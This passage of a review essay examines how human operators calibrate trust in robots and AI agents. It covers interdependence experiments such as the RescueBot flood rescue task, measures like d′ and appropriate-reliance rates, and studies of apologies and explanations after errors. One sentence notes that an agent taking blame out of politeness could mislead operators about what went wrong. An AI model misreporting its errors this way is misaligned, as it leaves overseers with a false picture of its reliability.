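The ability criterion would help calibration directly, since an agent that reports its own limits tells the operator when to trust it less. Prioritisation could work against the other criteria, because an agent that puts the commander's goals ahead of the operator's may be doing what it should and still lose the operator's trust. Chiou and Jessica Lee found support for the criteria in the literature, but their instrument was still untested.

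Chiou had earlier tested a related idea in the dissertation *Human-Agent Cooperation to Support Resilience* (2016). Each participant scheduled patients for one simulated hospital while an automated agent did the same for another, and the two could lend each other staff. In the first experiments, they negotiated, with one side requesting staff and the other accepting or refusing. In a later experiment with 50 participants, each side gave staff without any guarantee of getting some back. Chiou also varied how cooperative the agent was. Participants in the first experiments worked with a more cooperative agent and a less cooperative one in turn, while those in the later experiment worked with only one of the two.

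When people negotiated, they lent more staff to the cooperative agent. When they gave freely, their help to it was timelier, as measured by whether the agent could use the staff immediately. Giving freely also moved more staff between the hospitals and led to higher joint scores than negotiating, although the two were tested in separate experiments. The results support the claim that an agent's conduct towards people matters, but they concern cooperation and don't show whether people judged the agent correctly. In the free-giving experiment, returning more favours to the less cooperative agent did not improve the joint outcome.

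### Higher stakes and fewer alternatives

The main argument for interdependence is that it lets the operator see more of the agent and test it. A designer could provide much of that under supervisory control by displaying each step and adding a way to interrupt. If calibration then improved, those features would explain the improvement. An experiment therefore has to vary dependence itself to show what it contributes. *The Influence of Interdependence on Trust Calibration* (Verhagen et al., 2024) does this across four arrangements.

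Some effects of dependence are unhelpful. Under required interdependence, the operator's only alternative to relying on the agent is to give up the task. Even an operator with perfectly calibrated trust may therefore have to rely on an agent they know is poor. The agent's errors also do more damage, because they spoil the operator's part of the work as well as the agent's. This gives the operator a strong motive to pay attention, but makes it harder to test the agent at low risk.

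An operator who has to respond to the robot at every step also has less time to check whether its previous answer was right. Chiou and Jessica Lee warn that too much information can make people tired of making decisions, which may lead them to hand both the work and the feeling of responsibility to an available machine. In fast work, close interaction could therefore cause the overreliance it was supposed to prevent.

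### Who is to blame for a joint failure?

To learn from an outcome, the operator has to decide what caused it. If the robot drives to the wrong cavity, it may have misjudged where the reply came from, or the operator may have called out before the robot's motors had stopped. Echoes in the rubble could also have misled them both.

People do not always assign blame fairly. *Blaming yourself, your partner, or an unexpected event* (Hsiung, León et al., 2023) describes a computer game in which a player and a machine jointly steered a ball. Players blamed the machine when they lost and took the credit when they won. But when a delivery robot in a hospital behaved inexplicably, nurses blamed their colleagues for disturbing it. The players would trust the machine less than its performance warranted, while the nurses might trust the robot too much.

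Blame seems easier to assign when one party is clearly in charge. Safety+Health's *Who (or what) gets blamed when robots are involved* describes a study in which 164 people read about failures at work. They typically held the worker responsible when the worker was operating the robot, but were more willing to blame a robot that worked on its own. Joint action falls between these cases. Meier, Wylie and Laham note in *Who's to Blame?* that earlier research had examined single agents and supervised machines, and that little was known about how people divide blame when both parties act autonomously.

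Hsiung and colleagues had pairs of people stand in for a person and a robot in a joint physical task. Each pair lifted a box containing three bricks and a cup of water onto a table and back, four times. Some pairs heard a warning tone during two of the lifts and had to hold the box still until it stopped. The experimenters then told every pair, regardless of performance, that it had not won the prize. Participants who heard no tone blamed themselves more than their partner, while those who heard it blamed themselves, their partner and the tone about equally.

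Despite the failure, average trust in the partner rose from 4.03 to 4.47 on a five-point scale among the 30 people who heard the tone. Among the other 25, it rose from 3.96 to 4.12, a change small enough to be chance. The larger rise might be good calibration, because holding a box still together shows how a partner copes with a surprise, but it might equally be a feeling of solidarity. The evidence for any effect is also weak, and nobody in the experiment worked with a robot. A direct comparison of the two groups' final trust found no significant difference, although a regression that took blame into account did.

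### When social feelings distort judgement

Feelings of solidarity can arise with machines too. In the desert-survival experiment by Nass and colleagues, students who believed they shared an evaluation with the computer found the same information friendlier than other students did. They also scored higher on an index of openness to influence, which included trust in that information. *How Users Reciprocate to Computers* (Fogg and Nass, 1997) reports that people gave more help to a computer that had helped them earlier than to a different one. It also reports signs of retaliation.

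In the relational view, such reactions help make cooperation work, but they can also change trust when the agent's ability has not changed. Van der Hoorn, Neerincx and de Graaf (*I think you are doing a bad job!*, 2021) had 60 people play a game with a humanoid robot that blamed either itself or the human, correctly or incorrectly. People rated the robot more positively when it blamed itself for joint failures. An agent that correctly reports its own mistake gives the operator useful evidence, but one that takes the blame out of politeness may gain goodwill while misleading the operator about what went wrong.

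*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) defines trust as appropriate only when the system's trustworthiness causes it. An operator who trusts a good agent because it is friendly has the right amount of trust for the wrong reason, and will probably keep trusting it if it gets worse. In the teams simulated in *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026), warmth and other social factors had substantial effects on trust but hardly any on performance, and the team with an unreliable robot had the highest trust and the worst results. The modellers wrote the rules for how the simulated people came to trust a robot, so the result shows that trust can diverge from reliability in this way, but not that it commonly does.

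## How can one tell whether an operator's trust is well calibrated?

If the rescue robot's operator rates their trust in it at 4 out of 5, the rating alone doesn't show whether that is too much. A researcher also needs to know how good the robot is and have a way to compare that with the rating. Experimenters have tried several methods of comparison, which can lead to different conclusions about the same operator.

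### Calibration, resolution and specificity

In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See define calibration narrowly, as whether the level of trust matches the agent's capability. They add two other properties, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how much trust changes when capability changes. Specificity is whether trust attaches to a particular function or moment, or only to the agent as a whole.

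The rescue robot succeeds nine times in ten in dry rubble and five times in ten near running water. If half the site is wet and people are spread evenly over it, the average is seven in ten. An operator who expects seven in ten everywhere misjudges every section, but their trust is calibrated overall. It has no resolution because it is the same for dry and wet sections. A second operator expects 7.5 in ten in dry sections and 6.5 in wet ones, so their trust changes in the right direction but only a quarter as much as it should. A third expects ten in ten and six in ten, which gives their trust perfect resolution, but they overtrust the robot everywhere.

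Specificity can be functional or temporal. Operators show functional specificity when they trust the robot's driving but listen to its recordings themselves. They show temporal specificity when they adjust their trust as conditions change. If a pipe bursts during the search, an operator with high temporal specificity trusts the robot's hearing less from that moment, while one with low temporal specificity still bases trust on its long-run average performance.

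### Ratings of trust

Lee and See draw calibration as a diagonal line on a graph of trust against capability, with overtrust above the line and distrust below it. To place an operator on that graph, a researcher needs to measure trust and capability on the same scale. Questionnaires do not provide one, because a trust rating of 4 out of 5 does not mean that the operator expects the system to succeed 80% of the time.

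In *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023) found this problem throughout the field. They searched more than 1,000 papers and found 96 that tested ways of calibrating trust. Sixteen of these used the same established questionnaire, the Trust in Automation Scale. Some others asked a single improvised question, which is less reliable but interrupts the task less. Many established scales have separate items for what a system achieves, how it works and what its designers intended, but few researchers analysed these separately.

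A researcher could instead ask the operator how many of the next ten people the robot will find. The answer would be on the same scale as the robot's performance. However, it would measure what the operator believes about the robot, and the operator may still be unwilling to rely on the robot when a life is at stake.

Even an accurate trust rating doesn't show why an operator trusts a system. Peters and Scharlau (2025) point out in *Interacting with fallible AI* that people may trust a system because they see its abilities clearly or even though they cannot see them at all, and that the amount of trust doesn't reveal which is the case. They propose measuring distrust separately, since someone can use a system willingly and still double-check it.

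Questionnaires about a person's general tendency to trust machines are a poor way to judge whether an operator's trust is well calibrated. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment in which a scale of complacency about automation would have picked the wrong people as likely to overtrust it. When the automation's reliability was constant, people who scored high on complacency detected 53% of its failures, while low scorers detected 19%.

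### Comparing groups and calculating correlations

Most of the studies in the survey avoided the problem of scales by comparing ratings between groups. One group works with a reliable system and another with an unreliable one. If the first group reports more trust, the researchers conclude that people calibrate. Wischnewski and colleagues object that this is only a relative measure. Suppose one aid is right 90% of the time and another 60%, and their users expect 99% and 85%. Researchers would conclude that these users calibrate, because the first group trusts its aid more, even though both groups overtrust, by 9 and 25 percentage points.

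This limits what the studies can conclude about their remedies. If displaying the system's confidence widens the gap in trust between a good aid and a poor one, people are probably distinguishing between the two better, but they may still overtrust the poor one. Also, in 49 of the 96 papers, each participant experienced only one condition, and a person who experiences only one level of reliability cannot show whether their trust would change with it.

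The survey excluded studies that did not compare trust with the system's ability, such as those that only measured trust with and without an explanation. It excluded many medical papers because they tried to raise trust regardless of how good the system was, and only two medical papers remained. A rise in trust after an explanation may be an improvement or a new problem, and one cannot tell which without comparing trust with the system's ability.

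Correlation comes closer to what Lee and See mean by resolution. The researcher varies the agent's reliability, records trust each time, and calculates how closely the two move together. But a correlation ignores the overall level of trust, so the operator who expected ten and six from the rescue robot would score perfectly. It also ignores how much a person's trust changes. If an operator's trust collapses when reliability drops from 90% to 80%, the two have still moved together. Merritt and colleagues, who used a measure of this kind, warned that highly sensitive people may overreact and then rely on the automation badly.

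### Accepting and rejecting advice

Researchers can also assess trust from what operators do rather than what they report. In an experiment by Jensen and colleagues that the survey describes, participants looked for dangerous vehicles in a set of images and could check each image themselves or leave it to an automated aid. They earned credit for speed and accuracy, so the experimenters could calculate the ideal number of images to delegate. In one condition, delegating 18 images counted as overtrust and delegating 10 as undertrust. Eighteen of the survey's 96 papers used a behavioural measure like this. These measures can separate too much reliance from too little, but people also delegate for reasons other than trust, such as being busy or tired.

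The number of times an operator relies on the agent can also be misleading. In an invented example, an agent gives 100 pieces of advice, each a choice between two options, and 80 are right. Operator A accepts everything, operator B accepts 80% at random, and operator C accepts 76 of the 80 right pieces and 4 of the 20 wrong ones. A decision is appropriate if the operator accepts right advice or rejects wrong advice. A makes 80 appropriate decisions, B makes 68 on average, and C makes 92, although B and C accept advice equally often.

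| Operator | Right advice accepted (of 80) | Wrong advice accepted (of 20) | Total accepted | Appropriate decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 20 | 100 | 80 |
| B | 64 | 16 | 80 | 68 |
| C | 76 | 4 | 80 | 92 |

B makes 12 fewer appropriate decisions than A, who accepts all advice, even though B's acceptance rate exactly matches the agent's accuracy and could look like perfect calibration. An operator who cannot tell good advice from bad does best to accept all of it, provided that it is right more than half the time and that wrongly accepting advice is as bad as wrongly rejecting it. C accepts advice as often as B but can tell good advice from bad.

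Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023) show in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that how often a person accepts an AI system's recommendations only loosely determines how accurate the final decisions are. If the system is right 70% of the time and the person accepts 70% of its recommendations, between 40% and 100% of the final decisions will be correct. By the same reasoning, an operator who accepts 80 pieces of advice in the invented example could make between 60 and 100 appropriate decisions. An operator who accepts fewer than 60 will always do worse than the agent alone.

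The appropriate-reliance rate, which is the share of appropriate decisions, does distinguish B from C. But it gives the same score of 80 to A, who never catches an error, and to an operator who rejects all 20 wrong pieces of advice along with 20 right ones, a quarter of the good advice. In a search for survivors, missing every error and rejecting good advice would have very different consequences.

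*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) argues that the usual definition of appropriate reliance lacks statistical grounding and can lead to contradictions. It distinguishes the loss caused by following advice too often or too rarely from the loss caused by failing to tell cases apart. B and C follow the advice equally often, so the gap of 24 decisions between them is entirely the second kind of loss.

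Scoring by outcome also judges operators in hindsight. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) notes that people usually have no direct knowledge of whether a particular recommendation is right. If an operator accepts a kind of advice that has been right 95% of the time, and this time it is wrong, the appropriate-reliance rate counts this as a mistake even though accepting the advice was sensible.

### Signal detection

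Signal detection theory, which describes how people tell a signal from noise, gives a separate number for the ability that B lacks. Let H be the share of right advice that the operator accepts, and F the share of wrong advice that the operator accepts. The sensitivity index is

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, in standard deviations. For B, both shares are 0.80, so d′ is 0. For C, H is 76 ÷ 80, or 0.95, and F is 4 ÷ 20, or 0.20. The result is 1.64 − (−0.84), or about 2.5.

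A companion index, c, records how far the operator leans towards accepting:

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)].

Negative values mean the operator leans towards accepting advice. B scores −0.84 and C −0.40. Neither score is a fault in itself, because an operator should lean towards accepting advice that is usually right.

The formula cannot be used for A, since z is infinite when a share is exactly 1. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), an experiment on choosing uncrewed vehicles for missions, used a standard correction, which replaces a share of 1 with (n − 0.5) ÷ n, where n is the number of trials of that kind. For A this gives 79.5 ÷ 80 and 19.5 ÷ 20, and a d′ of about 0.5. A therefore appears to have some ability to tell good advice from bad, but only because there were more right pieces of advice than wrong ones. When many participants accept nearly everything, small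 values of d′ are weak evidence of this ability.

A rise in d′ doesn't always mean that operators catch more errors. If C accepted 79 of the right pieces instead of 76 and still accepted 4 of the wrong ones, d′ would rise from 2.5 to 3.1. A study that reports d′ should therefore report H and F as well.

The index also rises with operators' own skill at the task, even if they don't rely on the agent. Someone who never looks at the advice, and answers correctly 90% of the time whether the advice is right or wrong, will agree with 90% of the right advice and 10% of the wrong advice. Their d′ is about 2.6, slightly higher than C's.

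Peters and Scharlau had 131 people classify images twice, first alone and then with advice that supposedly came from an AI system. They used d′ to measure how well people classified the images, and calculated how much it changed between sessions, separately for right and wrong advice. If performance improves with right advice and worsens with wrong advice, people are following the advice whether or not it is right. If wrong advice leaves performance unchanged while right advice still improves it, they are relying on the advice appropriately.

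The method can reveal differences that acceptance rates miss. Participants told to be sceptical accepted about 77% of the advice, as did the others, but they gained slightly less from it when it was right. Practice may still account for part of any improvement, because everyone saw the same material in both sessions.

### Why a team is harder to score

To use any of these measures, one must know how good the agent is, or which of its outputs were right. An experimenter can usually establish this in advance when the agent only gives advice, because advice that is right on 80 trials out of 100 is right on those trials whoever the operator is. In joint action, however, the agent's success depends partly on the operator, so its trustworthiness is not fixed.

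Suppose the rescue robot identifies the right cavity 90% of the time if the operator calls out after its motors have stopped, and 60% of the time if the operator calls too early. With the same robot, an expert who always waits will get the right answer 90% of the time, and a novice who waits half the time will get it 75% of the time. If both expect the robot to be right 90% of the time, the expert's trust is well calibrated and the novice's is too high. Once the novice learns to wait every time, that expectation becomes correct, even though neither the novice's trust nor the robot has changed.

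An operator's trust can also change the performance it is measured against. An operator who distrusts the robot may stop it from listening for long enough, which makes it less accurate. The operator then has low trust in an agent that performs badly, which every measure would count as good calibration. To detect the problem, the researcher would have to test how the robot performs when someone lets it finish. That means measuring the agent separately for each way an operator might behave, which takes many more trials.

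An easier solution is to compare trust with something the operator cannot affect. In *The Influence of Interdependence on Trust Calibration in Human-Machine Teams*, Verhagen, Marcu and colleagues had participants search for victims with a virtual agent that also advised them three times about approaching rain. The advice was right, then wrong, then right, so its accuracy to date was 100%, 50% and 67%, whatever the participants did. They correlated these figures with the trust ratings participants gave after each episode.

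This gives a clear benchmark only for the weather advice. The joint actions in the experiment were clearing obstacles and carrying victims, and the questionnaire asked about the agent in general, including how likeable it was. A participant who stopped believing the forecasts but rightly kept trusting the agent to carry victims would have shown good functional specificity, but their general rating might have barely changed, which would have weakened the correlation.

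The appropriate-reliance rate in the same experiment, which was the share of advice so far that a participant had handled correctly, has a different weakness. The agent correctly advised taking shelter twice and wrongly advised carrying on once. A participant who ignored the agent and always took shelter would therefore have scored 100%, while one who always followed its advice would have ended on 67%. Verhagen and colleagues note that nobody could make an informed estimate of the agent's accuracy before its first piece of advice.

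Measures of acceptance can't be used with some teams. Wischnewski and colleagues point out that these measures suit systems whose output people can accept or reject one piece at a time. When someone hands over a whole task, as in a self-driving car, researchers can at most observe when the person takes back control. They can't observe even that under required interdependence, as when an operator and a robot have to lift a beam together. Researchers could still record how often the operator checks the robot's grip or slows the lift, but a careful operator might do both with a robot they trust completely.

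## What happens to trust when interdependence is varied and the agent makes a mistake?

The most direct test of whether interdependence improves trust calibration is a rescue experiment by Verhagen and colleagues in which an agent gave rain forecasts. They varied how much the participant and the agent needed each other, and tracked how trust changed when the agent's second forecast was wrong.

### Four ways to share a rescue

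The 80 participants came from personal contacts at the university, and 69 of them were between 18 and 24. Each steered a figure through a flooded town, drawn as a grid on a laptop screen. Each participant and the agent, RescueBot, had ten minutes to find eight injured victims and carry them to a collection point. Boulders, trees and stones blocked the entrances to the areas they had to search. A critically injured victim earned six points and a mildly injured one three, for a maximum of 36.

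Twenty people worked under each of four arrangements:

- *Complete independence*: the participant and RescueBot could each clear every obstacle and carry every victim alone.
- *Complementary independence*: only RescueBot could clear obstacles, and only the participant could carry victims.
- *Optional interdependence*: each could do everything alone, but working together was four times as fast.
- *Required interdependence*: they had to clear every obstacle and carry every victim together.

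The name of the complementary arrangement is a little misleading, because a participant could not reach a victim behind a boulder until RescueBot had moved it. However, only the optional and required arrangements included joint actions.

Heavy rain fell after two, four and six minutes, for ten seconds each time. Participants caught outside lost ten points, more than a quarter of the maximum score, and could not move until the rain stopped. RescueBot advised taking shelter the first and third times, but wrongly advised carrying on the second time. After each shower, it told participants whether its advice had been right. After the wrong advice, it also explained that it had mistaken heavy rain for light rain and said it was "really sorry". The game then paused while participants rated their trust on eight items, each from 1 to 5.

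### Trust before and after the error

| Arrangement | Trust after first advice (right) | After second (wrong) | After third (right) | Correlation of trust with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete independence | 3.91 | 3.24 | 3.69 | 0.42 |
| Complementary independence | 3.87 | 3.31 | 3.64 | 0.40 |
| Optional interdependence | 4.19 | 3.13 | 3.53 | 0.60 |
| Required interdependence | 4.14 | 3.01 | 3.73 | 0.69 |

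Trust fell significantly in all four groups after the agent's wrong advice and rose significantly after its next right advice. Final trust was still significantly lower than initial trust in the two groups with joint actions, by 0.66 points under optional interdependence and 0.41 under required interdependence, but did not differ significantly from initial trust in the two groups without them. Trust changed differently over time across the four groups (p < 0.025), although the groups did not differ significantly at any single time point.

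Trust also followed the agent's accuracy so far most closely in the groups with joint actions. Verhagen and colleagues conclude that joint actions lead to more accurate calibration, which they think may also explain why trust did not fully recover in these groups. This explanation makes sense because an agent that has been wrong once in three attempts has a worse record than one that has been right on its only attempt.

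Participants' behaviour provided no such support. The share of advice they handled appropriately did not differ significantly between the arrangements, ending at 62% in three groups and 58% in the group with the optional arrangement. Because these rates are cumulative, readers can use them to calculate how many of the 20 people in each group followed each piece of advice.

| Arrangement | Followed first advice (right) | Followed second (wrong) | Followed third (right) |
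|---|---|---|---|
| Complete independence | 13 | 12 | 16 |
| Complementary independence | 16 | 15 | 16 |
| Optional interdependence | 13 | 15 | 17 |
| Required interdependence | 16 | 18 | 19 |

Under required interdependence, 18 people followed the wrong advice, compared with 12 under complete independence. This difference could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.06 in an exact test), but it is no evidence that depending on the agent made people better at spotting a bad forecast. They had little opportunity to spot one, because RescueBot was their source of forecasts and had been right the only time they had tested it.

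The required group also followed the third piece of advice most often, although its trust had just fallen furthest. One reason may be that taking shelter uses only a few seconds, while participants who ignore a correct warning lose ten points, so even someone who seriously doubts the agent is better off going indoors. Following that advice is therefore weak evidence of trust.

### Was trust better calibrated, or only more reactive?

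The claim that joint actions improve calibration rests mostly on the four correlations, which Verhagen and colleagues did not compare with one another. The usual test for a difference between two correlations is

z = (artanh r₁ − artanh r₂) ÷ √(1 ÷ (n₁ − 3) + 1 ÷ (n₂ − 3)),

where r₁ and r₂ are the correlations, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of ratings, and artanh, the inverse hyperbolic tangent, puts correlations on a scale where their random error is about the same size everywhere. Each group supplied 60 ratings. For required interdependence against complete independence, this gives (0.848 − 0.448) ÷ 0.187, or about 2.1, just above the conventional threshold of 1.96. For optional interdependence against complete independence it gives only about 1.3.

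Even these values are rough, because the formula treats the 60 ratings as unrelated when they came from 20 people who each gave three. This could make the evidence look either stronger or weaker than it is. The test of the pattern over time accounts for the repeated ratings, so it is better evidence that trust moved differently in the four groups, though it doesn't show that trust moved to the right level.

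A correlation can't show that either, because it doesn't depend on the overall level of trust. Trust fell by more than one point in the groups with joint actions and by 0.67 or less in the others, and a larger drop produces a higher correlation if the ratings are otherwise equally scattered. Whether the larger drop was an improvement depends on how far trust should have fallen, which ratings from 1 to 5 can't show.

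The correlation across the whole group also weakens if some people rate every machine generously and others harshly, even if everyone reacts to the error in the same way. By the last rating, the standard deviation of trust was 0.30 under required interdependence and 0.63 under complete independence. Part of the difference between the correlations of 0.69 and 0.42 may therefore reflect more similar answers in the required-interdependence group.

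The incomplete recovery in the groups with joint actions is also less striking because trust recovered only partly in all four groups. The required group regained 64% of the trust it had lost, compared with 67% under complete independence and 59% under complementary independence, but the optional group regained only 38%. Both groups with joint actions had started with higher trust, and the required group ended with the highest trust of all four. In the groups without joint actions, trust ended 0.22 and 0.23 points below its starting level, differences too small to distinguish from chance with 20 people per group.

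Something about acting jointly, or expecting to, probably made the agent's error lower trust more. Differences in how many people got caught in the second shower do not seem to explain the result. More people got caught under required interdependence than under complete independence, because more had followed the wrong advice, and losing ten points might well lower trust. However, in the complementary and optional groups, 15 people got caught in each group, yet trust fell by 0.56 in the complementary group and 1.06 in the optional group.

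Verhagen and colleagues speculate that perceived risk may explain this. They think relying on a partner for joint work feels riskier, so people need more trust to begin with and lower it more sharply when it turns out to be too high. They did not measure perceived risk.

The experiment could hardly test Johnson and Bradshaw's argument that operators learn which parts of an agent's work deserve trust by working closely with it. RescueBot told all participants whether its advice had been right, so people who carried victims with it learned no more about its forecasts than people who worked alone. The joint actions also never went wrong. A better test would have the agent lose its grip on a victim or misjudge a boulder, and would measure trust in its lifting and its forecasting separately. Verhagen and colleagues propose introducing failures during joint actions next, but their purpose is to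 study more serious errors.

The design also lacked a group in which the agent made no mistake, and everyone received the advice in the same order. Trust might drift over six minutes as the novelty wears off or the flooding slows everyone down. Such drift probably explains little of a one-point drop immediately after an error, but it could explain some of the 0.2 points that trust did not regain in the groups without joint actions.

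### Related experiments on interdependence

Marcu's (2023) bachelor thesis, *The Influence of Interdependence Relationships on Trust Repair Strategies and Collaboration Fluency*, used the same rain task in a smaller experiment with 30 participants. It compared complete independence with a more realistic mixture, in which the participant and the robot had to remove rocks together, could remove stones together or alone, and each had some tasks that only they could do. Interdependence affected how trust responded to the error, but not how trust recovered afterwards or how fluent the collaboration felt. This agrees with the idea that joint work mainly changes the reaction to a mistake. However, Marcu co-authored the larger experiment and two of its researchers supervised the thesis, so the two studies are not independent confirmations. Verhagen (2026), in *Transparent and Explainable Agents for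 Human-Agent Teaming*, a dissertation that includes the larger experiment, still calls that experiment's result "first evidence".

In *Task Interdependence in Human-Robot Teaming* (Zhao, Henrichs and Mutlu, 2020), participants did an assembly task with a physical robot under pooled, sequential or reciprocal interdependence. A sensor recorded their heart rate variability, which changes with stress. People in the reciprocal arrangement were less stressed and saw the robot more as a collaborator than people in the other two. How safe they felt did not depend on the arrangement.

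These results make the explanation based on risk a little less plausible. If close interdependence made a robot feel riskier to rely on, one might expect more stress, or at least a lower sense of safety. But physical safety beside a robot arm differs from the risk of losing points to a bad forecast, so the two experiments do not contradict each other. Seeing the robot as a collaborator fits the slightly higher initial trust in the groups with joint actions, but it does not show that people judge the robot's abilities correctly. People who welcome a robot more warmly may simply have more trust to lose when it makes a mistake.

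### Apologies and explanations

RescueBot apologised before participants rated their trust, so the ratings after the wrong advice reflect both the trust lost and any trust the apology restored. Researchers call these effects trust violation and trust repair. An earlier experiment separated them, also using three pieces of advice that were right, wrong and right. In *Trust repair in human-agent teams*, Kox, Kerstholt and colleagues (2021) had 66 people, mostly students, play a game that resembled a first-person shooter. Participants had to get back to their base while short of ammunition, and a robot companion told them whether it detected enemies. An experimenter secretly controlled the robot from the next room.

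The robot's second report, that it detected no enemies, led participants into an encounter with one. After they had shot their way out and rated their trust, the robot admitted that its advice had been wrong. Depending on the participant, it also expressed regret, gave an explanation, did both, or did neither. The explanation was that the enemy had been carrying an ally's weapon, which had caused the robot to misclassify the enemy. The robot then gave its third piece of advice, and participants rated their trust again before finding out whether that advice was right.

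On a seven-point scale, average trust fell from 5.06 to 4.01 after the error and rose to 4.44 after the repair message. The rise was clearly significant only in the group whose message included both regret and an explanation. It was borderline with regret alone (p = 0.056) and not significant with an explanation alone (p = 0.14) or with neither (p = 0.20). Kox and colleagues conclude that regret is crucial and that an explanation strengthens its effect.

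However, the groups already differed before the robot sent any repair message. The people who were about to receive both regret and an explanation trusted the robot significantly less than those about to receive only one of the two, although all of them had had the same experience until then. Trust then rose most steeply in the group that received both, but some of that rise may not have been caused by the message, because a group that scores unusually low at one measurement tends to score closer to the average at the next anyway. This group also ended up with less trust than the group that received neither regret nor an explanation.

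After the error, people in every group said they were much less willing to follow the next piece of advice, and the messages had no detectable effect on this. The paper reports an average willingness of 6.09 before the error on a scale it describes as having six points, so one of those figures must be wrong. An apology has limited practical value if it changes how people feel about an agent but not whether they would follow its advice.

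Unlike an apology, an explanation can also help operators calibrate their trust. Regret contains no information about how well the robot will perform next time, so an operator whose trust rises after "I am really sorry" has no better reason to trust it than before. The explanation reveals that the robot confuses enemies with allies when they carry the wrong weapon, which should lower trust in that situation and might restore it elsewhere. Some participants said afterwards that the explanation had reassured them, while others became more suspicious because they realised that the robot was working at the edge of its abilities. Averaging these opposite reactions makes the explanation appear to have no effect, even though the suspicious participants may have understood it correctly.

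Researchers still disagree about when a robot should apologise. Kox and colleagues cite earlier work in which an apology helped only if it came when the person next had to decide whether to trust the robot. *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (Webb and Hunt, 2026) summarises a later review of verbal repair, which found that apologies work better soon after the error.

*Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025) found that trust was harder to repair when a partner let someone down by choice than when it made an error, whether the partner was a human or a robot. RescueBot's forecast and the missed enemy were both errors of ability, so the results of those experiments may not apply to an agent that deliberately leaves its partner to pursue another goal.

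### When the agent keeps making mistakes

RescueBot was wrong only once, but an agent that misjudges one recording in ten will fail its operator repeatedly. Researchers usually compare four responses, which *Having The Right Attitude* (Esterwood and Robert, 2022) defines as apologies (expressing regret), denials (rejecting blame), explanations (giving the reason) and promises (undertaking to do better). In that paper's experiment, the effectiveness of these responses after three violations depended on a person's attitude towards robots in general.

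Esterwood and Robert (2023), in *Three Strikes and you are out!*, tested the same four responses on people whose robot co-worker repeatedly made mistakes. There were 240 participants, according to the University of Michigan School of Information's *Robot* (2023). After three mistakes, none of the responses had fully restored the robot's perceived trustworthiness. Apologies, explanations and promises restored the belief that the robot meant well, but not the belief that it was able or honest. Denials were consistently the least effective.

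The timing of the mistakes may have contributed. *When Robots Say No* (2025) points out that the robot kept making mistakes, so there may not have been time to repair trust before the next one. An experiment with a long run of good performance between mistakes might give a different result.

It is also not obvious that trust should have recovered. A robot that has failed three times has shown that it is not very good at the task, and an operator who trusts it as much as before is probably wrong. For calibration, the way the responses failed is rather reassuring, because people accepted that the robot had good intentions but still doubted its ability. Esterwood draws a compatible practical lesson, that a robot should master a new task before it tries to regain trust.

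Other studies suggest that words lose their effect as errors accumulate. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) tracked people's trust in a robot on construction-style tasks through a success, a scripted failure and an apology. The apology made people feel better about the interaction but only partly restored their belief in the robot's reliability. After one failure, 90% were willing to let the robot try again, but after two, only 63% were. More optimistic participants tolerated a single error and were largely indifferent to the apology, while pessimistic ones wanted to see the robot correct its mistake. The researchers recommend that after repeated errors a robot switch to checking its work or asking a person to confirm it, which would protect both the task and trust.

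*Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) reviews earlier findings and lists an apology combined with an explanation among the most effective repairs. It adds that specific explanations work better than generic acknowledgements, and that promises may backfire if the robot fails again. Breaking the promise is a second violation. In the online experiment of *A robot should compensate for its mistakes* (2025), where the robot also violated trust repeatedly, compensation worked best, raising both trust and willingness to work with the robot again. Compensation is better evidence of good intentions than an apology because it requires the agent to give something up, or at least gives the person something, but it is not evidence of ability.

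Trust repair seems to have a small effect overall. *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* (Hindi, 2025) reports on a meta-analysis by Esterwood and Robert that compared repair with no repair across 22 studies and 3,763 participants. Apologies and explanations worked best, and the overall effect was statistically significant, but Esterwood describes it as "so small that it's not practically meaningful". RescueBot's apology is therefore unlikely to explain much of the difference between the four arrangements, especially since every group heard the same apology.

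### Losing trust faster than gaining it

According to a 2021 meta-analysis cited in *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams*, trust falls about 1.5 times as much after a failure as it rises after a success. In the rain experiment, trust fell 1.5 to 1.7 times as much after the wrong advice as it rose after the next correct advice in three of the groups, and about 2.7 times as much in the optional group.

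A simple invented rule shows what such an asymmetry does to calibration. Suppose an operator's trust is the success rate they expect from the agent, between 0 and 100%. After each success, trust closes a fraction a of the remaining gap to 100%. After each failure, it loses a fraction b of its current value. If the agent succeeds with probability p, trust eventually fluctuates around

average trust = (p × a) ÷ (p × a + (1 − p) × b).

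If a and b are equal, this is simply p, so the operator is well calibrated on average. If failures weigh 1.5 times as much as successes, the operator expects too little:

| Agent's success rate | Average trust, equal weights | Average trust, failures weigh 1.5 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 86% |
| 70% | 70% | 61% |
| 50% | 50% | 40% |

Under this rule, the asymmetry matters most for a mediocre agent and hardly at all for a very good one. The rule also suggests that reacting strongly to errors can harm calibration in the long run, even if it improves the correlation over three ratings. If joint actions make operators react more strongly to failures but not to successes, they could end up undertrusting an agent that is only fairly reliable, but three pieces of advice are far too few to test this.

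Costly failures justify demanding a higher chance of success before relying on the agent, but not underestimating that chance.

People also differ in how asymmetrically their trust changes. Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, studied this in 51 people who supervised a simulated group of robots. The robots flew in a ring over a 50-by-50-kilometre region, looking for 30 survivors. Supervisors set the width of the ring with a slider. Widening it sped up the search but made the robots worse at confirming survivors. Supervisors reported each change in their trust in steps of 5%, and the simulation paused if they had reported nothing for 45 seconds. They could also earn points by solving subtraction problems, so they never gave the robots their full attention.

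The model predicts trust at the next moment from trust now:

next trust = A × current trust + B × performance + G.

Performance is the robots' recent speed at finding survivors compared with their longer record. A determines how much of the current trust carries over, B how strongly trust responds to performance, and G is a constant drift. Earlier models of this kind used one set of values throughout, so trust had to respond to good and bad performance in the same way. Williams and colleagues use one set when the robots are doing worse than their record and another when they are matching or beating it.

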